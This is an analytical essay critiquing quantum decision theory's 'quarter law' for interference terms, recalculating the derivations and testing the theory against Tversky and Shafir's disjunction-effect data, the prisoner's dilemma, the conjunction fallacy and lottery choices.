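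The arrows for the two routes to accepting have lengths of 0.587 and 0.543, the square roots of the routes' joint probabilities. If they were at right angles, their sum would have a squared length of 0.64, the classical average. They are 116° apart, so they partly cancel, and the squared length is 0.36. The arrows for refusing are shorter, at 0.394 and 0.453, but they are only 38° apart and reinforce each other, which raises the squared length from 0.36 to 0.64.

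The two uncertainty factors differ in size even though the interference terms are the same size. An uncertainty factor is the interference term divided by its largest possible size, which depends on the joint probabilities. Accepting was the more common choice after both results, so its maximum is larger. A shift of 0.28 is about 44% of the maximum for accepting and 79% of the maximum for refusing. Whenever people favour accepting after both a win and a loss, the factor for refusing must be the larger of the two for the terms to cancel.

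This calculation works backwards from the observed acceptance rate of 0.36. The angles restate the three acceptance rates in another form, and Yukalov and Sornette have no separate measurement to compare them with. The angles also describe the group rather than individuals. If some of the 98 people would almost always have accepted after either result, they could contribute hardly any interference, and the rest would need a factor for refusing even closer to 1 than 0.785.

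### Uncertainty aversion supplies the sign

The calculation does not require the interference term for accepting to be negative. Reversing the signs of both interference terms while keeping the joint probabilities the same changes the angles to 64° and 142°. Alternation still holds, but 92% of people would accept the second bet without knowing the result of the first. The same mathematics would then describe people who are more willing to gamble when they lack that information.

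Yukalov and Sornette choose the sign of the interference term based on uncertainty aversion. They reason that people become less likely to act as uncertainty grows, so the term must be negative for acting and positive for doing nothing. *Mathematical Structure of Quantum Decision Theory* defines one prospect as more attractive than another, and so as having the larger interference term, if it has at least one of four features: a more certain gain, a more uncertain loss, acting under certainty, or "being passive under uncertainty". The last feature is a psychological assumption, and it determines the direction of the disjunction effect.

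Yukalov and Sornette argue that uncertainty frightens people and that fear paralyses them, so they refuse the bet or put off buying the vacation. They compare the undecided gambler to a rabbit that sits still in front of an approaching boa instead of running away. They cite general evidence that people dislike uncertainty, but they have no measurements of fear in people who faced these choices.

Uncertainty aversion in its usual sense fits the gamble poorly. The standard demonstration is the Ellsberg paradox, in which people prefer a bet with stated odds to an equivalent bet whose odds they do not know. Tversky and Shafir's participants knew all the odds. Refusing the second bet also does not remove the uncertainty, because a person who refuses still does not know whether they have won $200 or lost $100. Accepting widens the range of possible totals, but it does so whether or not people know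 the first result.

Another of Yukalov and Sornette's examples shows that the effect depends on an aversion to acting. Shafir and Tversky described investors who expected share prices to fall after a US presidential election, whoever won. Many would have sold once they knew the winner, but they held their shares until the result was in. Yukalov and Sornette count selling as the act and holding as inaction, so their principle correctly predicts that uncertainty makes investors more likely to hold. A plain dislike of uncertain outcomes would predict the opposite, because investors could avoid exposure to the result by selling before the election.

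If fear causes the effect, calming people should weaken it. Yukalov and Sornette expect a detailed explanation of the possible outcomes to calm people, and they describe reasoning as a kind of therapy for the aversion. They cite earlier experiments in support, including Tversky and Shafir's, so this was not a new prediction. Tversky and Shafir also reported a narrower finding in *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, that people obeyed the sure-thing principle once they were aware of their own preferences under each outcome. This fits the fear account, but it fits at least as well with Tversky and Shafir's view that people are reluctant to think each outcome through.

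Better tests would use distraction, food, drink or drugs, which Yukalov and Sornette suggest might also reduce the aversion, and with it the disjunction effect. Distraction is the most useful because it could separate the two accounts. It should weaken the effect if the cause is fear, but leave it intact or strengthen it if the cause is a failure to think through the outcomes.

A large online experiment by Broekaert and colleagues provides direct evidence about the sign of the interference. They varied whether people saw the bets with a known first result before or after those with an unknown one. They also offered each person ten single gambles and classed anyone who turned down at least one as more risk averse. Of these more cautious people, the 207 who saw the known results first gambled slightly less when the result was unknown, a difference on the edge of statistical significance (p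 = 0.045, or 0.062 after a correction for ties). The 222 who saw the unknown results first gambled more when the result was unknown than after either a win or a loss, a clear difference (p = 0.0002 or smaller in both comparisons).

Risk aversion differs from uncertainty aversion, so the experiment does not measure the trait QDT relies on. But a rule that always makes the interference term for acting negative cannot produce an increase in gambling. Yukalov and Sornette could reply that an unknown result deters people only after they have experienced knowing the result. The theory would then need a rule for when the aversion applies, and that rule would have to account for the order of the questions.

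## Where does the estimate of one quarter come from?

To predict an acceptance rate instead of working backwards from it, QDT needs an independent estimate of the interference term. Yukalov and Sornette use the quarter law, which puts the term's average size at 0.25. They base it on non-informative priors, probability distributions meant to represent complete ignorance of a quantity. The usual choice is a uniform distribution, which treats all values in a range as equally likely.

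Yukalov and his co-authors have published at least five derivations, all of which give one quarter. The corrections and alternative averages below are independent calculations that Yukalov and his co-authors do not report.

### Setting every unknown to one half

The first derivation in Yukalov and Sornette's 2011 paper starts from the interference formula, with each joint probability written as a product:

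|q(AX)| = 2 |φ(AX)| √[P(A given X₁) · P(X₁) · P(A given X₂) · P(X₂)]

The size of the uncertainty factor, |φ|, lies between 0 and 1. With no other information, they give it a uniform prior, so its average is 1/2. The four probabilities under the square root also lie between 0 and 1. They give each of these a uniform prior too, and replace each by its average, 1/2. The square root of (1/2)⁴ is 1/4, so:

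|q(AX)| = 2 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/4

The same steps give 1/4 for refusing, and uncertainty aversion then makes the term for accepting negative.

This calculation is exact for someone who has tossed a fair coin and is as likely to accept as to refuse after either result. All four probabilities are then 1/2, and only the uncertainty factor is unknown. For everyone else, putting averages under a square root is a shortcut that changes the answer.

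### Half zero, half uniform

The same paper offers another argument, meant to cover prospects of any kind. It drops the formula and treats the size of the interference term as a random number between 0 and 1, with an unknown distribution. Yukalov and Sornette consider two "limiting cases". In one, all the probability sits at zero, so nobody shows any interference. In the other, the distribution is uniform from 0 to 1, with an average of 1/2. They model the unknown distribution as an equal mixture of the two:

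average |q| = ½ × 0 + ½ × ½ = ¼

The estimate depends on the choice of cases and on the equal weights. If the uniform distribution had a weight of 0.8, the average would be 0.4. It is also unclear why a uniform distribution counts as a limit. The opposite extreme to "everyone at zero" is "everyone at one", and an equal mixture of those two averages 1/2.

### Uniform, beta and triangular priors

In their 2013 paper on the conditions for interference, Yukalov and Sornette keep the sign of the term. It can then range from −1 to 1, and a uniform distribution over that range has a density of 1/2. They calculate a typical positive value by integrating over the positive half of the range, and a typical negative value from the other half:

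q₊ = ∫₀¹ ½ q dq = ¼ and q₋ = −¼

Yukalov and Sornette (2014), in *Manipulating decision making of typical agents*, add two arguments for this result. One is that the uniform distribution has the largest Shannon entropy, a standard measure of how much a distribution leaves undecided. The other is that several different distributions lead to the same number:

- a symmetric beta distribution for |q|, which can peak at 1/2 or pile up near 0 and 1, depending on a parameter α
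- a quadratic distribution, 6(|q| − ½)², which is highest at 0 and ±1 and falls to zero at ±½
- a triangular distribution, which peaks at ±½

They conclude that the quarter law is not an ad hoc assumption. *Quantum decision theory in simple risky choices* (2016) repeats the derivation with the same three alternatives and takes their agreement as a sign that the law is general.

Take 100 people whose interference terms follow the uniform distribution. About 50 have positive terms, which average +½, and about 50 have negative terms, which average −½. The integral for q₊ comes out at ¼ because it adds up only the positive terms and then divides by all 100 people. This is half the average size of the terms, which is ½ when their signs are ignored. An experiment on such a group would not find ¼ either, because the group average is zero if the signs are evenly mixed and −½ if uncertainty aversion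 makes everyone's term negative.

The beta, quadratic and triangular distributions all give ¼ because each spreads the sizes symmetrically around ½. Any distribution that does this has an average size of ½, and if plus and minus signs are equally likely, its half-range integral is ¼. Their agreement therefore adds no support to the estimate.

Yukalov and Sornette's 2016 paper on inconclusive measurements gives what they call "probably the simplest" derivation, which does start from the average size of the terms. They represent each prospect by two spikes in a density, at q and −q, and state that the total area under the density is 1. A uniform density from −1 to 1 then has a height of ½, and the average size is ¼. However, two spikes per prospect give a total area of 2, so the uniform density should have a height of 1, which makes the average size ½ again.

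### Midpoints of the allowed range

A more recent derivation avoids this error. Because p = f + q and a probability must lie between 0 and 1, the interference term q must lie between −f and 1 − f. *Quantum Operation of Affective Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a review of the theory, estimates any unknown quantity as the midpoint of its range. The utility factor f is unknown and lies between 0 and 1, so its estimate is ½. A negative q lies between −f and 0, so its estimated range is −½ to 0, with a midpoint of −¼. A positive q lies between 0 and 1 − f, and the same steps give +¼.

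The arithmetic is sound, but the derivation of 0.25 assumes that f is unknown, whereas the review's formula for two options, p = f ± 0.25, uses a known value of f. When f is known, the estimate should be the midpoint of the range that f allows, which is −f/2 for the less attractive option. In the gamble, f is 0.64, so the estimate would be −0.32 and the predicted acceptance rate 0.32. The quarter law predicts 0.39, and the observed rate of 0.36 lies between the two predictions.

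For other values of f, the two rules differ more. If an average of 90% of people accept when they know the result, the quarter law predicts that 65% will accept without knowing it. The midpoint rule predicts 45%, because it always halves the probability of the less attractive option. An experiment could distinguish the rules, but the reasoning behind the quarter law supports the midpoint rule at least as well.

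The midpoint derivation also makes no use of interference. *Quantum Operation of Affective Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that numerical estimates require "a number of assumptions not related to quantum theory". In *Dynamic probabilistic decision networks*, Yukalov and Yukalova (2026) argue that a classical brain needs no quantum description, and they derive the same ±¼ for the influence of emotions on choice in entirely classical terms. Data that agreed with the quarter law would therefore not show that choice probabilities come from amplitudes.

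### Taking the averages properly

The 2011 product formula does depend on interference, so we should calculate its result without the shortcut, because the average of a square root is generally not the square root of the average. For example, the average of 0 and 1 is 0.5, whose square root is about 0.71, but the average of their square roots is 0.5. For a number spread uniformly between 0 and 1, the average square root is 2/3.

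Suppose that the two conditional probabilities, P(A given X₁) and P(A given X₂), are independent and uniform. Together they contribute 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. The probabilities of winning and losing cannot be independent, because they add up to 1. If P(X₁) is uniform, the average of √[P(X₁)(1 − P(X₁))] is π/8, or about 0.39. With |φ| uniform and independent of the rest, the average size of the interference term is:

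2 × 1/2 × 4/9 × π/8 = π/18 ≈ 0.17

The uniform prior on |φ| is also questionable. The uncertainty factor is the cosine of an angle, and someone who knows nothing about the angle could just as well give it a uniform prior. The average size of the cosine is then 2/π, about 0.64, rather than 1/2, because the cosine changes slowly near its extremes and so more angles give values close to them. The average interference term becomes 2 × 2/π × 4/9 × π/8 = 2/9, or about 0.22.

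Ignorance of an angle and ignorance of its cosine are thus different assumptions, and QDT contains no rule for choosing between them. The appeal to maximum entropy does not settle the matter, because it also requires a prior decision about which quantity to spread evenly. In the gamble, moreover, the coin is known to be fair, which replaces π/8 by ½. The possible averages are:

| Assumptions about the probabilities | Size of φ uniform | Angle uniform |
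|---|---|---|
| All four equal ½ | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Conditional probabilities and P(X₁) uniform | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Conditional probabilities uniform, fair coin | 0.22 | 0.28 |

One quarter is near the middle of these numbers, so it is a reasonable rough guess for the formula taken on its own, but assuming ignorance is not enough to determine it. For the 1992 gamble, the lowest and highest entries would give acceptance rates of about 0.47 and 0.32.

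### The upper limit on interference

All six averages consider accepting without refusing. By interference alternation, the two interference terms must have the same size, so each must fit within the limits for both choices:

|q| ≤ 2 × the smaller of √[p(AX₁) p(AX₂)] and √[p(BX₁) p(BX₂)]

Given the known acceptance rates in the gamble, uniform priors for both uncertainty factors would make the average size 0.32 for accepting and 0.18 for refusing. Those sizes have to be equal, so the priors contradict each other.

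The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard result about sums of products, gives a general ceiling. Applied to the four joint probabilities, it states that:

√[p(AX₁) p(AX₂)] + √[p(BX₁) p(BX₂)] ≤ √[P(X₁) P(X₂)]

Twice the smaller square root is at most the sum of the two square roots. That sum is at most √[P(X₁) P(X₂)], which is never more than ½. The interference term can reach ½ only if all four joint probabilities are ¼.

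A uniform spread of sizes from 0 to 1 is therefore impossible for two intentions with two forms each, since half of it lies above the ceiling of ½. In the mixture of zero and a uniform spread, reducing the range to 0 to ½ lowers the average to ⅛. The derivations from a range of −1 to 1 should have given an average size of ½. Halving their range lowers this to ¼, which matches the original answer because the two errors cancel.

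This suggests the best available argument for the quarter law, which is that one quarter is the midpoint between no interference and the most the formula ever allows. But only people who are indifferent after either result can reach that maximum. For the 1992 gamble, the joint probabilities for refusing lower the maximum to about 0.357. A uniform prior from 0 to 0.357 averages 0.18, which would put acceptance at 0.46. The majority would still switch to refusing, but by a much narrower margin than Tversky and Shafir observed.

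The same calculation works for people whose acceptance rates are unknown. With a fair coin and independent uniform priors on the two conditional probabilities, the maximum interference term averages π/12, or about 0.26. If each person's interference term is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and their maximum, it averages π/24, or about 0.13. Under these assumptions, one quarter is close to the average maximum and about twice the average interference term.

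The largest possible interference term also shrinks when one outcome is much more likely than the other. If the chance of having won is 95%, √(0.95 × 0.05) is about 0.22, so an interference term of 0.25 is impossible whatever people would do after each result. The interference formula thus predicts a weaker effect for lopsided bets, while the quarter law gives the same estimate regardless of the odds.

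An example in Yukalov and Sornette's 2014 paper goes far beyond the limit. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, and defecting pays more whatever the other player does. In Tversky and Shafir's experiments, 3% of players cooperated when they knew the other had defected, and 16% when they knew the other had cooperated. When they did not know, 37% cooperated. Yukalov and Sornette average the two known rates to get a utility factor of about 0.10. They then add 0.25, on the grounds that people tend to cooperate, and predict a rate of 0.35.

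The prediction is close to the observed rate, but the formula for two intentions with two forms each cannot produce either number. If the other player is equally likely to cooperate or defect, the joint probabilities of cooperating along with each of those choices are 0.08 and 0.015. The interference term can add at most 2√(0.08 × 0.015), about 0.07, to their sum, so the probability of cooperation cannot exceed about 0.16. Even if any belief about the opponent is allowed, the maximum is only 0.19.

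The theory could allow for the observed cooperation rate by adding more unresolved events. If a choice has n routes instead of two, interference can multiply its probability by as much as n. Even for a choice between two fully described lotteries, the 2014 paper adds a hidden event with two forms: the decision maker's confidence in the task and in their own judgement, and their disbelief. But nobody observes such events, so if the theory is free to add them, it no longer has a ceiling that data could contradict.

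### Probabilities below zero

Subtracting 0.25 from a utility factor smaller than 0.25 gives a negative probability. If 10% of people choose an option on average when they know the outcome, and not knowing makes it less attractive, the quarter law gives a probability of −0.15. The amplitude formula can't produce such a result, because its probabilities are squares. The quarter law can, because it assigns the same size to every interference term, whatever the joint probabilities are.

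In 2014, Yukalov and Sornette kept the result between 0 and 1 with a "retract function", which replaces any number below 0 with 0 and any number above 1 with 1. For two options, the probabilities still add up to 1. But the rule predicts that nobody will choose an unattractive option whose utility factor is 0.25 or less, which is a much stronger claim than that the shift is typically one quarter.

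In the 2016 paper on inconclusive measurements, Yukalov and Sornette suggested letting the size of the term depend on f:

|q| ∝ f^μ (1 − f)^ν

Here μ and ν are positive, and the term vanishes as f approaches 0 or 1. The details were left to later work. With two options, alternation requires μ = ν, because swapping the options swaps f and 1 − f. The simplest case that never gives a negative probability is |q| = f(1 − f). It gives 0.23 for the 1992 gamble and reaches 0.25 only at f = ½, so one quarter would be the maximum of |q|, not its average.

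*Quantum Operation of Affective Artificial Intelligence* also describes a model for choices between lotteries in which the size of the term cannot exceed the smaller of two option weights that add up to 1. If those weights also serve as the utility factors, every probability stays between 0 and 1. But the model's parameters are fitted to data, and the quarter law was appealing because it needed no fitting. Yukalov and Yukalova keep the fixed estimate and remind readers that f + q must remain between 0 and 1.

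The difficulty grows with the number of options. To extend the quarter law, Yukalov and Sornette rank the options from most to least attractive and give the interference terms a uniform prior that respects this order. They conclude that the gaps between neighbouring terms are equal on average. Alternation centres the terms on zero, and an average size of ¼ fixes the gap:

| Number of options | Interference terms |
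|---|---|
| 2 | ¼, −¼ |
| 3 | ⅜, 0, −⅜ |
| 4 | ⅜, ⅛, −⅛, −⅜ |
| Very many | evenly spaced from almost ½ to almost −½ |

If three options are equally useful, each has a utility factor of 1/3. Adding the terms gives probabilities of 0.71, 0.33 and −0.04. The last is negative even in this most neutral case, and setting it to zero raises the total to 1.04. With many options, most utility factors must be small while the most negative terms approach −½, so negative results become hard to avoid.

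### An average over many people

Yukalov and Sornette present one quarter as a typical value rather than a constant. In 2011 they argued that interference terms vary between people and over time, but that a theory of how often people make a choice needs only a typical value. They compared this value to the representative agent in economics, a single imaginary person who stands for a varied group. In 2014 they repeated that the terms "are not fixed by the values ±1/4" and can differ in particular cases.

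This defence answers the objection that people vary. A person who shows no disjunction effect is not evidence against the quarter law, and neither is a modest departure from 0.25 in one experiment. But the defence treats a prior as if it described a population. A uniform prior represents what a theorist does not know, and the people in an experiment need not be distributed uniformly. Similarly, someone who doesn't know how common left-handedness is might wrongly guess that half of all people are left-handed.

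The derivations also estimate a slightly different average from the one that experiments measure, because they average the size of the interference term and ignore its sign, while a change in the acceptance rate reflects both. Suppose that everyone's interference term has a size of 0.25, and that it is negative for 80% of people and positive for the rest. The average size is 0.25, but acceptance falls by only 0.15. The two agree only if uncertainty pushes everyone the same way. If acceptance falls by 0.25 across a group, the average individual size is therefore at least 0.25, and larger if some people react in the opposite direction.

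It is also unclear how firm a prediction the law makes. *Quantum decision theory in simple risky choices* describes it as a quantitative prediction for the average in any experiment, provided there is no additional prior information. Yukalov and Sornette (2018), in *Quantitative Predictions in Quantum Decision Theory*, keep one quarter for that case and adjust the estimate when they know how ambiguous a set of gambles is. By the same reasoning, the choices people make when they know the outcome should also count as information, and experiments on the disjunction effect always include those choices.

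## How well does the estimate fit the data its authors used?

The quarter law's estimate is within 0.03 of the observed rate in both of the 1992 problems to which Yukalov and Sornette apply it. They calculate the estimate by averaging the two known-outcome rates and subtracting 0.25. In the table below, the middle column shows the same calculation for the three separate groups who answered the gamble question. The last row gives independently calculated sampling errors.

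| | Gamble, same 98 people | Gamble, separate groups of 71 | Vacation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate after a win or a pass | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Rate after a loss or a fail | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Utility factor, f | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.555 |
| Predicted rate, f − 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.305 |
| Observed rate, outcome unknown | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Observed interference term, q | −0.28 | −0.25 | −0.235 |
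| Standard error of q | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The predicted rates use no fitted parameter and no answers from people who did not know the outcome. This makes them a better test than the angles, which Yukalov and Sornette calculated from the observed rate. But Tversky and Shafir had published their results 16 years before the theory first appeared, so the predicted rates are not forecasts.

### What the sampling errors allow

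Yukalov and Sornette call the observed terms indistinguishable from 0.25 within a "typical statistical error of 20%", but don't show where the 20% comes from. The standard error of a share p among n people is √[p(1 − p)/n], or 0.048 for the 36% who accepted without knowing the result. The utility factor averages two rates, so its error is smaller, about 0.034. If the answers are independent, the two errors combine to √(0.048² + 0.034²), or 0.059. That is 21% of 0.28, so 20% is about right for one standard error.

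The same 98 people answered all three versions, so the three sets of answers may not be independent. But calculating the error directly from the eight patterns of individual answers also gives 0.059.

A 95% range extends about two standard errors either way, from −0.16 to −0.40. Zero is far outside this range, so chance does not explain the effect in this sample. The range includes effects the size of the one-quarter estimate, but also effects of one fifth and one third. Pooling all three columns of the table gives an average size of 0.26 ± 0.04, with a 95% range of about 0.18 to 0.33. Different priors meant to represent ignorance lead to averages between 0.17 and 0.32, and the pooled data exclude only the lowest. The data support an effect of roughly one quarter, but they can't show that Yukalov and Sornette chose the right priors.

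### Paying five dollars to wait

The vacation problem fits less well once all its options are counted. Yukalov and Sornette describe a choice between going on vacation and abstaining, but the students had three options. Sacramento State's *Decision Making & Reasoning*, a set of teaching notes, lists them: buy the holiday, do not buy it, or pay a non-refundable $5 to keep the offer open until the day after tomorrow. Each version of the question went to a different group, of about 67 students. Tversky and Shafir reported these shares:

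| | Passed | Failed | Average | Unknown | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.555 | 0.32 | −0.235 |
| Do not buy | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.07 | −0.07 |
| Pay $5 to wait | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.305 | 0.61 | +0.305 |

Yukalov and Sornette count 68% of the students who did not know their result as abstaining, but most of these students paid to postpone the decision. Only 7% turned the vacation down, half the average share among students who knew their result. If fear had paralysed the students who did not know, this share should have been higher, because turning the vacation down meant doing nothing.

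A defender of the theory could count postponement as inaction, since *Quantum Operation of Affective Artificial Intelligence* contrasts activity under uncertainty with "passive waiting". But these students paid to wait, whereas refusing was free and required even less of them. Tversky and Shafir's account fits their choices more easily. In *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, they suggest that someone who lacks a clear reason to accept an option "may opt for another option", which need not be passive.

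Yukalov and Sornette's extension of the quarter law to three options uses interference terms of +⅜, 0 and −⅜. If waiting is the most attractive option under uncertainty and buying the least, the predicted shares are 0.68 for waiting, 0.14 for refusing and 0.18 for buying. The observed share of buyers was 0.32, about two standard errors above the prediction. The closer prediction of 0.305 depends on merging refusing and waiting, whose shares moved in opposite directions.

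The interference formula itself barely accommodates the result. Under the formula, an unknown outcome can at most double an option's share, and the share of students who paid to wait exactly doubled, from 0.305 to 0.61. Taken at face value, this requires an uncertainty factor of 1, the largest possible value, for every student who might have waited. Sampling error allows for a somewhat lower factor, but not for much difference between students.

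The $5 option also weakens the vacation problem as evidence against the sure-thing principle. Some students might want a trip only to celebrate a pass, and others only to console themselves after a fail, so it is sensible for them to pay $5 to learn the result first. Suppose that 32% would buy in either case, 22% only after passing, 25% only after failing and 21% in neither case. If everyone whose decision depends on the result pays to wait, and so do two thirds of those who would never buy, the shares for an unknown result are 32% buying, 61% waiting and 7% refusing. These match the observed figures, although nobody in this population has broken the principle. Each student answered only one version, so there are no individual records that could rule out this explanation. The gamble experiment is more informative because it had no option to wait and its individual records exist.

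### Which move in the prisoner's dilemma is an act?

In *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), Shafir and Tversky reported their prisoner's dilemma experiment, in which cooperation rose to 37% when players did not know their opponent's move. Eighty people played a series of games, each game against a different unknown opponent, without learning the outcomes.

Most players defected in every condition, so the effect appears in the group's rate of cooperation but does not reverse the majority choice. The utility factor for cooperating is 0.095, so the interference term is about +0.275, which exceeds the limit given by the formula for two intentions with two forms each.

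The sign of the term is a separate problem. In the gamble, uncertainty aversion makes the term for acting negative, so a prediction for the prisoner's dilemma depends on which move counts as acting. In the story that gives the game its name, a prisoner defects by testifying against the other and cooperates by staying silent. If defecting is the act, uncertainty makes it less likely and cooperation rises, as it did. But a player in an experiment picks one of two moves, and neither is more active than the other. Cooperating could equally count as the act that people avoid under uncertainty, because it exposes them to betrayal. The same rule would then subtract 0.25 from 0.095 and predict that nobody cooperates.

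*Quantum Operation of Affective Artificial Intelligence* uses neither reading. It introduces a "propensity for cooperation", which makes cooperating the attractive option. This gives the correct sign, but the propensity should be at least as strong when a player knows that the opponent has cooperated. In that case, 84% of players defected. To fit the data, the propensity would have to appear when the opponent's move is unknown and mostly disappear when the move is known, even if the opponent cooperated. Shafir and Tversky propose instead that people who don't know the opponent's move fail to consider each possible move separately.

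The fit also depends on the choice of experiment. According to the review, tests of the prisoner's dilemma have given results "very close to each other". Moreira and Wichert (2016), in *Quantum-Like Bayesian Networks for Modeling Decision Making*, collected defection rates from five studies, including Shafir and Tversky's. In all five, cooperation rose above the classical average when players didn't know the other player's move, but the increase ranged from 0.07 to 0.275 and averaged about 0.17. The review tests its estimate on the study with the largest increase.

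The gamble, the vacation and the prisoner's dilemma are also a weak test of any formula, because people chose the option in question at similar rates in all three when the outcome was unknown (36%, 32% and 37%). Guessing one third every time, without using the known-outcome rates, would give errors of 0.03, 0.01 and 0.04. The quarter law's errors are 0.03, 0.015 and 0.025.

### The conjunction fallacy

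Yukalov and Sornette also apply the theory to the conjunction fallacy, the error of judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. In the best-known example, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most say she is more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. This can't be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

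In QDT, let A be "Linda is a bank teller", X₁ "she is a feminist" and X₂ "she is not". Someone who judges A alone has left the second question open, so the two routes interfere, and uncertainty aversion makes the term negative. The judged probability of A falls below that of A and X₁ together if:

|q(AX)| > p(AX₂)

Yukalov and Sornette use data from a 1990 study by Shafir, Smith and Osherson, who asked students to judge 28 pairs of characteristics. Fourteen pairs combined characteristics that did not go together, such as "bird watcher" and "truck driver". For these pairs, the average judged probability was 0.22 for the first characteristic alone and 0.346 for both together. Yukalov and Sornette calculate an average interference term of −0.28 ± 0.06 and report that this agrees with the quarter law.

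The agreement comes from assuming that, for incompatible pairs, the probability of A is ½ whether or not the person has the second characteristic. This makes the utility factor ½ for every pair, so the interference term is the judged probability of A minus ½. Students gave Linda a 0.241 chance of being a bank teller, so her term is −0.259, and the other 13 terms come from the same subtraction. The calculation does not use the judged probability of the combination, which is what makes the answers a fallacy, so the average term would still have been −0.28 if none of the students had committed the fallacy. For these data, the quarter law predicts only that people will give a probability of about 0.25 to a characteristic that the description does not suggest.

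The assumption is also implausible, because it means that Linda has an even chance of being a bank teller once we know whether she is a feminist, although students who lacked that information put the chance at about a quarter. One of the pairs contradicts the assumption. If the probability of A is always ½, the probability of A and X₁ together is half the probability of X₁, so it cannot exceed 0.5. But the students' average for being both a knitter and a correspondent was 0.58. The theory's equations then give a probability of −0.08 for being a knitter but not a correspondent.

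The ±0.06 measures how much the pairs differ from one another, not the uncertainty of their average. Recalculating it from the 14 values gives about 0.07. The individual terms range from −0.11 to −0.37, and the standard error of their mean is 0.02.

Yukalov and Sornette leave out the other 14 pairs, whose characteristics seemed to go together. The averages for these pairs were 0.537 for one characteristic and 0.567 for both, too close to show a fallacy at the accuracy they assume. They argue that one characteristic in such a pair almost certainly implies the other, which removes the uncertainty and the interference. But one of these pairs was "chess player" and "professor", and someone who plays chess is not almost certain to be a professor.

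*Quantum Operation of Affective Artificial Intelligence* repeats the test without the quantum formula. For the single question, it starts from ½ and subtracts 0.25, because "bank teller" is an uncertain description of Linda. For the combination, it gives each of the four possibilities a utility factor of ¼, ranks them by attractiveness, and adds the terms that the extended quarter law prescribes:

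| | Term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Not a bank teller, feminist | +⅜ | 0.625 |
| Bank teller, feminist | +⅛ | 0.375 |
| Not a bank teller, not a feminist | −⅛ | 0.125 |
| Bank teller, not a feminist | −⅜ | −0.125 |

The review compares 0.25 and 0.375 with the observed averages of 0.22 and 0.346, which are close, but it omits the last probability in the table, −0.125. The two rows in which Linda is a bank teller add up to 0.375 − 0.125 = 0.25, exactly the probability for the single question, so the calculation obeys the law of total probability. It produces the fallacy, in which "bank teller and feminist" is more probable than "bank teller", only because the probability of "bank teller and not feminist" is negative.

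### Does the conjunction fallacy imply a disjunction effect?

Yukalov and Sornette predict that a disjunction effect should also appear wherever people commit the conjunction fallacy. They knew of no experiment that had looked for both at once.

For the derivation, they introduce a second option, B, which means declining to judge whether Linda is a bank teller. They assume that people who know whether she is a feminist are as likely to judge as to decline. A negative interference term for judging then implies an equal positive one for declining, so that:

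p(BX) = p(AX) + 2|q(AX)|

The fallacy alone does not imply that people would decline to judge more often than they judge when the second characteristic is unknown. The students assigned probabilities to A and had no option to decline, so they never chose whether to answer. The prediction also assumes equal starting preferences. Yukalov and Sornette define the disjunction effect as a reversal of the majority preference, and equal preferences leave no majority to reverse.

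Without that assumption, the implication fails even for the looser, group-level effect. Suppose that X₁ has a probability of 0.9, and that A has a probability of 0.6 given X₁ and 0.1 given X₂. The joint probability of A and X₁ is then 0.54. If people judge A alone to have a probability of 0.50, they commit the conjunction fallacy. But there is no disjunction effect, because 0.50 lies between 0.1 and 0.6. An experiment that found the fallacy without the disjunction effect would refute Yukalov and Sornette's claim, but not the interference formula, which allows this example.

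### Choices between lotteries

Yukalov's review also tests the quarter law on 18 choices between pairs of lotteries that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky studied. In one, people could take 2.4 units of money for certain, or a gamble with a 33% chance of 2.5, a 66% chance of 2.4 and a 1% chance of nothing. The expected values are almost equal, so each option has a utility factor of about ½. The review identifies the certain option as the more attractive one and predicts that 75% of people will choose it; 82% did.

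To decide which lottery is more attractive, the review multiplies each payoff x by 30 raised to the power of its probability p, and adds up the results:

Q = Σ x · 30^p

The rule gives the certain option a score of 72 and the gamble 30.3. Its constant of 30 assumes that people are indifferent between a payoff with a 75% chance and one ten times larger with a tenth of the chance. The rule picks the majority's choice in all 18 pairs, which is much better than chance. The average share choosing the favoured lottery was 0.77, against a prediction of 0.75, and the average interference term was 0.27.

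The record is less impressive as a test of the theory because Yukalov devised the rule decades after Kahneman and Tversky published the choices. Kahneman and Tversky had picked problems that would show clear preferences expected utility could not explain, so the large majorities are unsurprising. Individual terms ranged from 0.06 to 0.44. According to the review, the rule might work less well when the lotteries' utility factors differ strongly. The choices test whether 0.25 is a typical departure from a utility-based estimate, but they don't involve an unknown earlier event, like the first bet, whose two outcomes could interfere.

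A larger set of lotteries, in an experiment where 142 people made each choice twice, two weeks apart, gave an average of 0.22. Before averaging, the review removes every pair whose observed departure from the utility factor was below 0.1 in both sessions, because it treats such differences as noise. Removing the smallest departures raises the average, so if the true average were well below one quarter, this would hide part of the shortfall.

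The remaining set also includes five lotteries with a utility factor of zero, though 27% to 45% of people chose each one. The review counts these whole shares as interference terms. But in the amplitude formula, a utility factor of zero means that both routes have zero probability, so there can be no interference. These five cases raise the average, but they contradict the formula that the interference term came from.

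### Does talking remove the interference?

Yukalov and Sornette suggest that interference should weaken when people consult one another. They cite experiments by Charness, Levin and Karni (2008), in which the conjunction fallacy became much less common once participants could communicate. In physics, interactions between a quantum system and its surroundings can destroy interference, a process called decoherence. Yukalov and Sornette propose that conversation does the same to the strategic state. Their 2011 paper leaves the details to later work and gives no formula relating the amount of conversation to the loss of interference, so this is an interpretation of a known result.

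Later papers extended the theory to groups. *Evolutionary Processes in Quantum Decision Theory* describes a "quantum intelligence network" of decision makers, and in *Quantum Operation of Affective Artificial Intelligence* the members of a network exchange information over many steps while the influence of emotion on their choices fades. Applied to the gamble, this gives a testable prediction that players who discuss the second bet with others, none of whom knows the result of the first, should show a smaller disjunction effect than players who decide alone.

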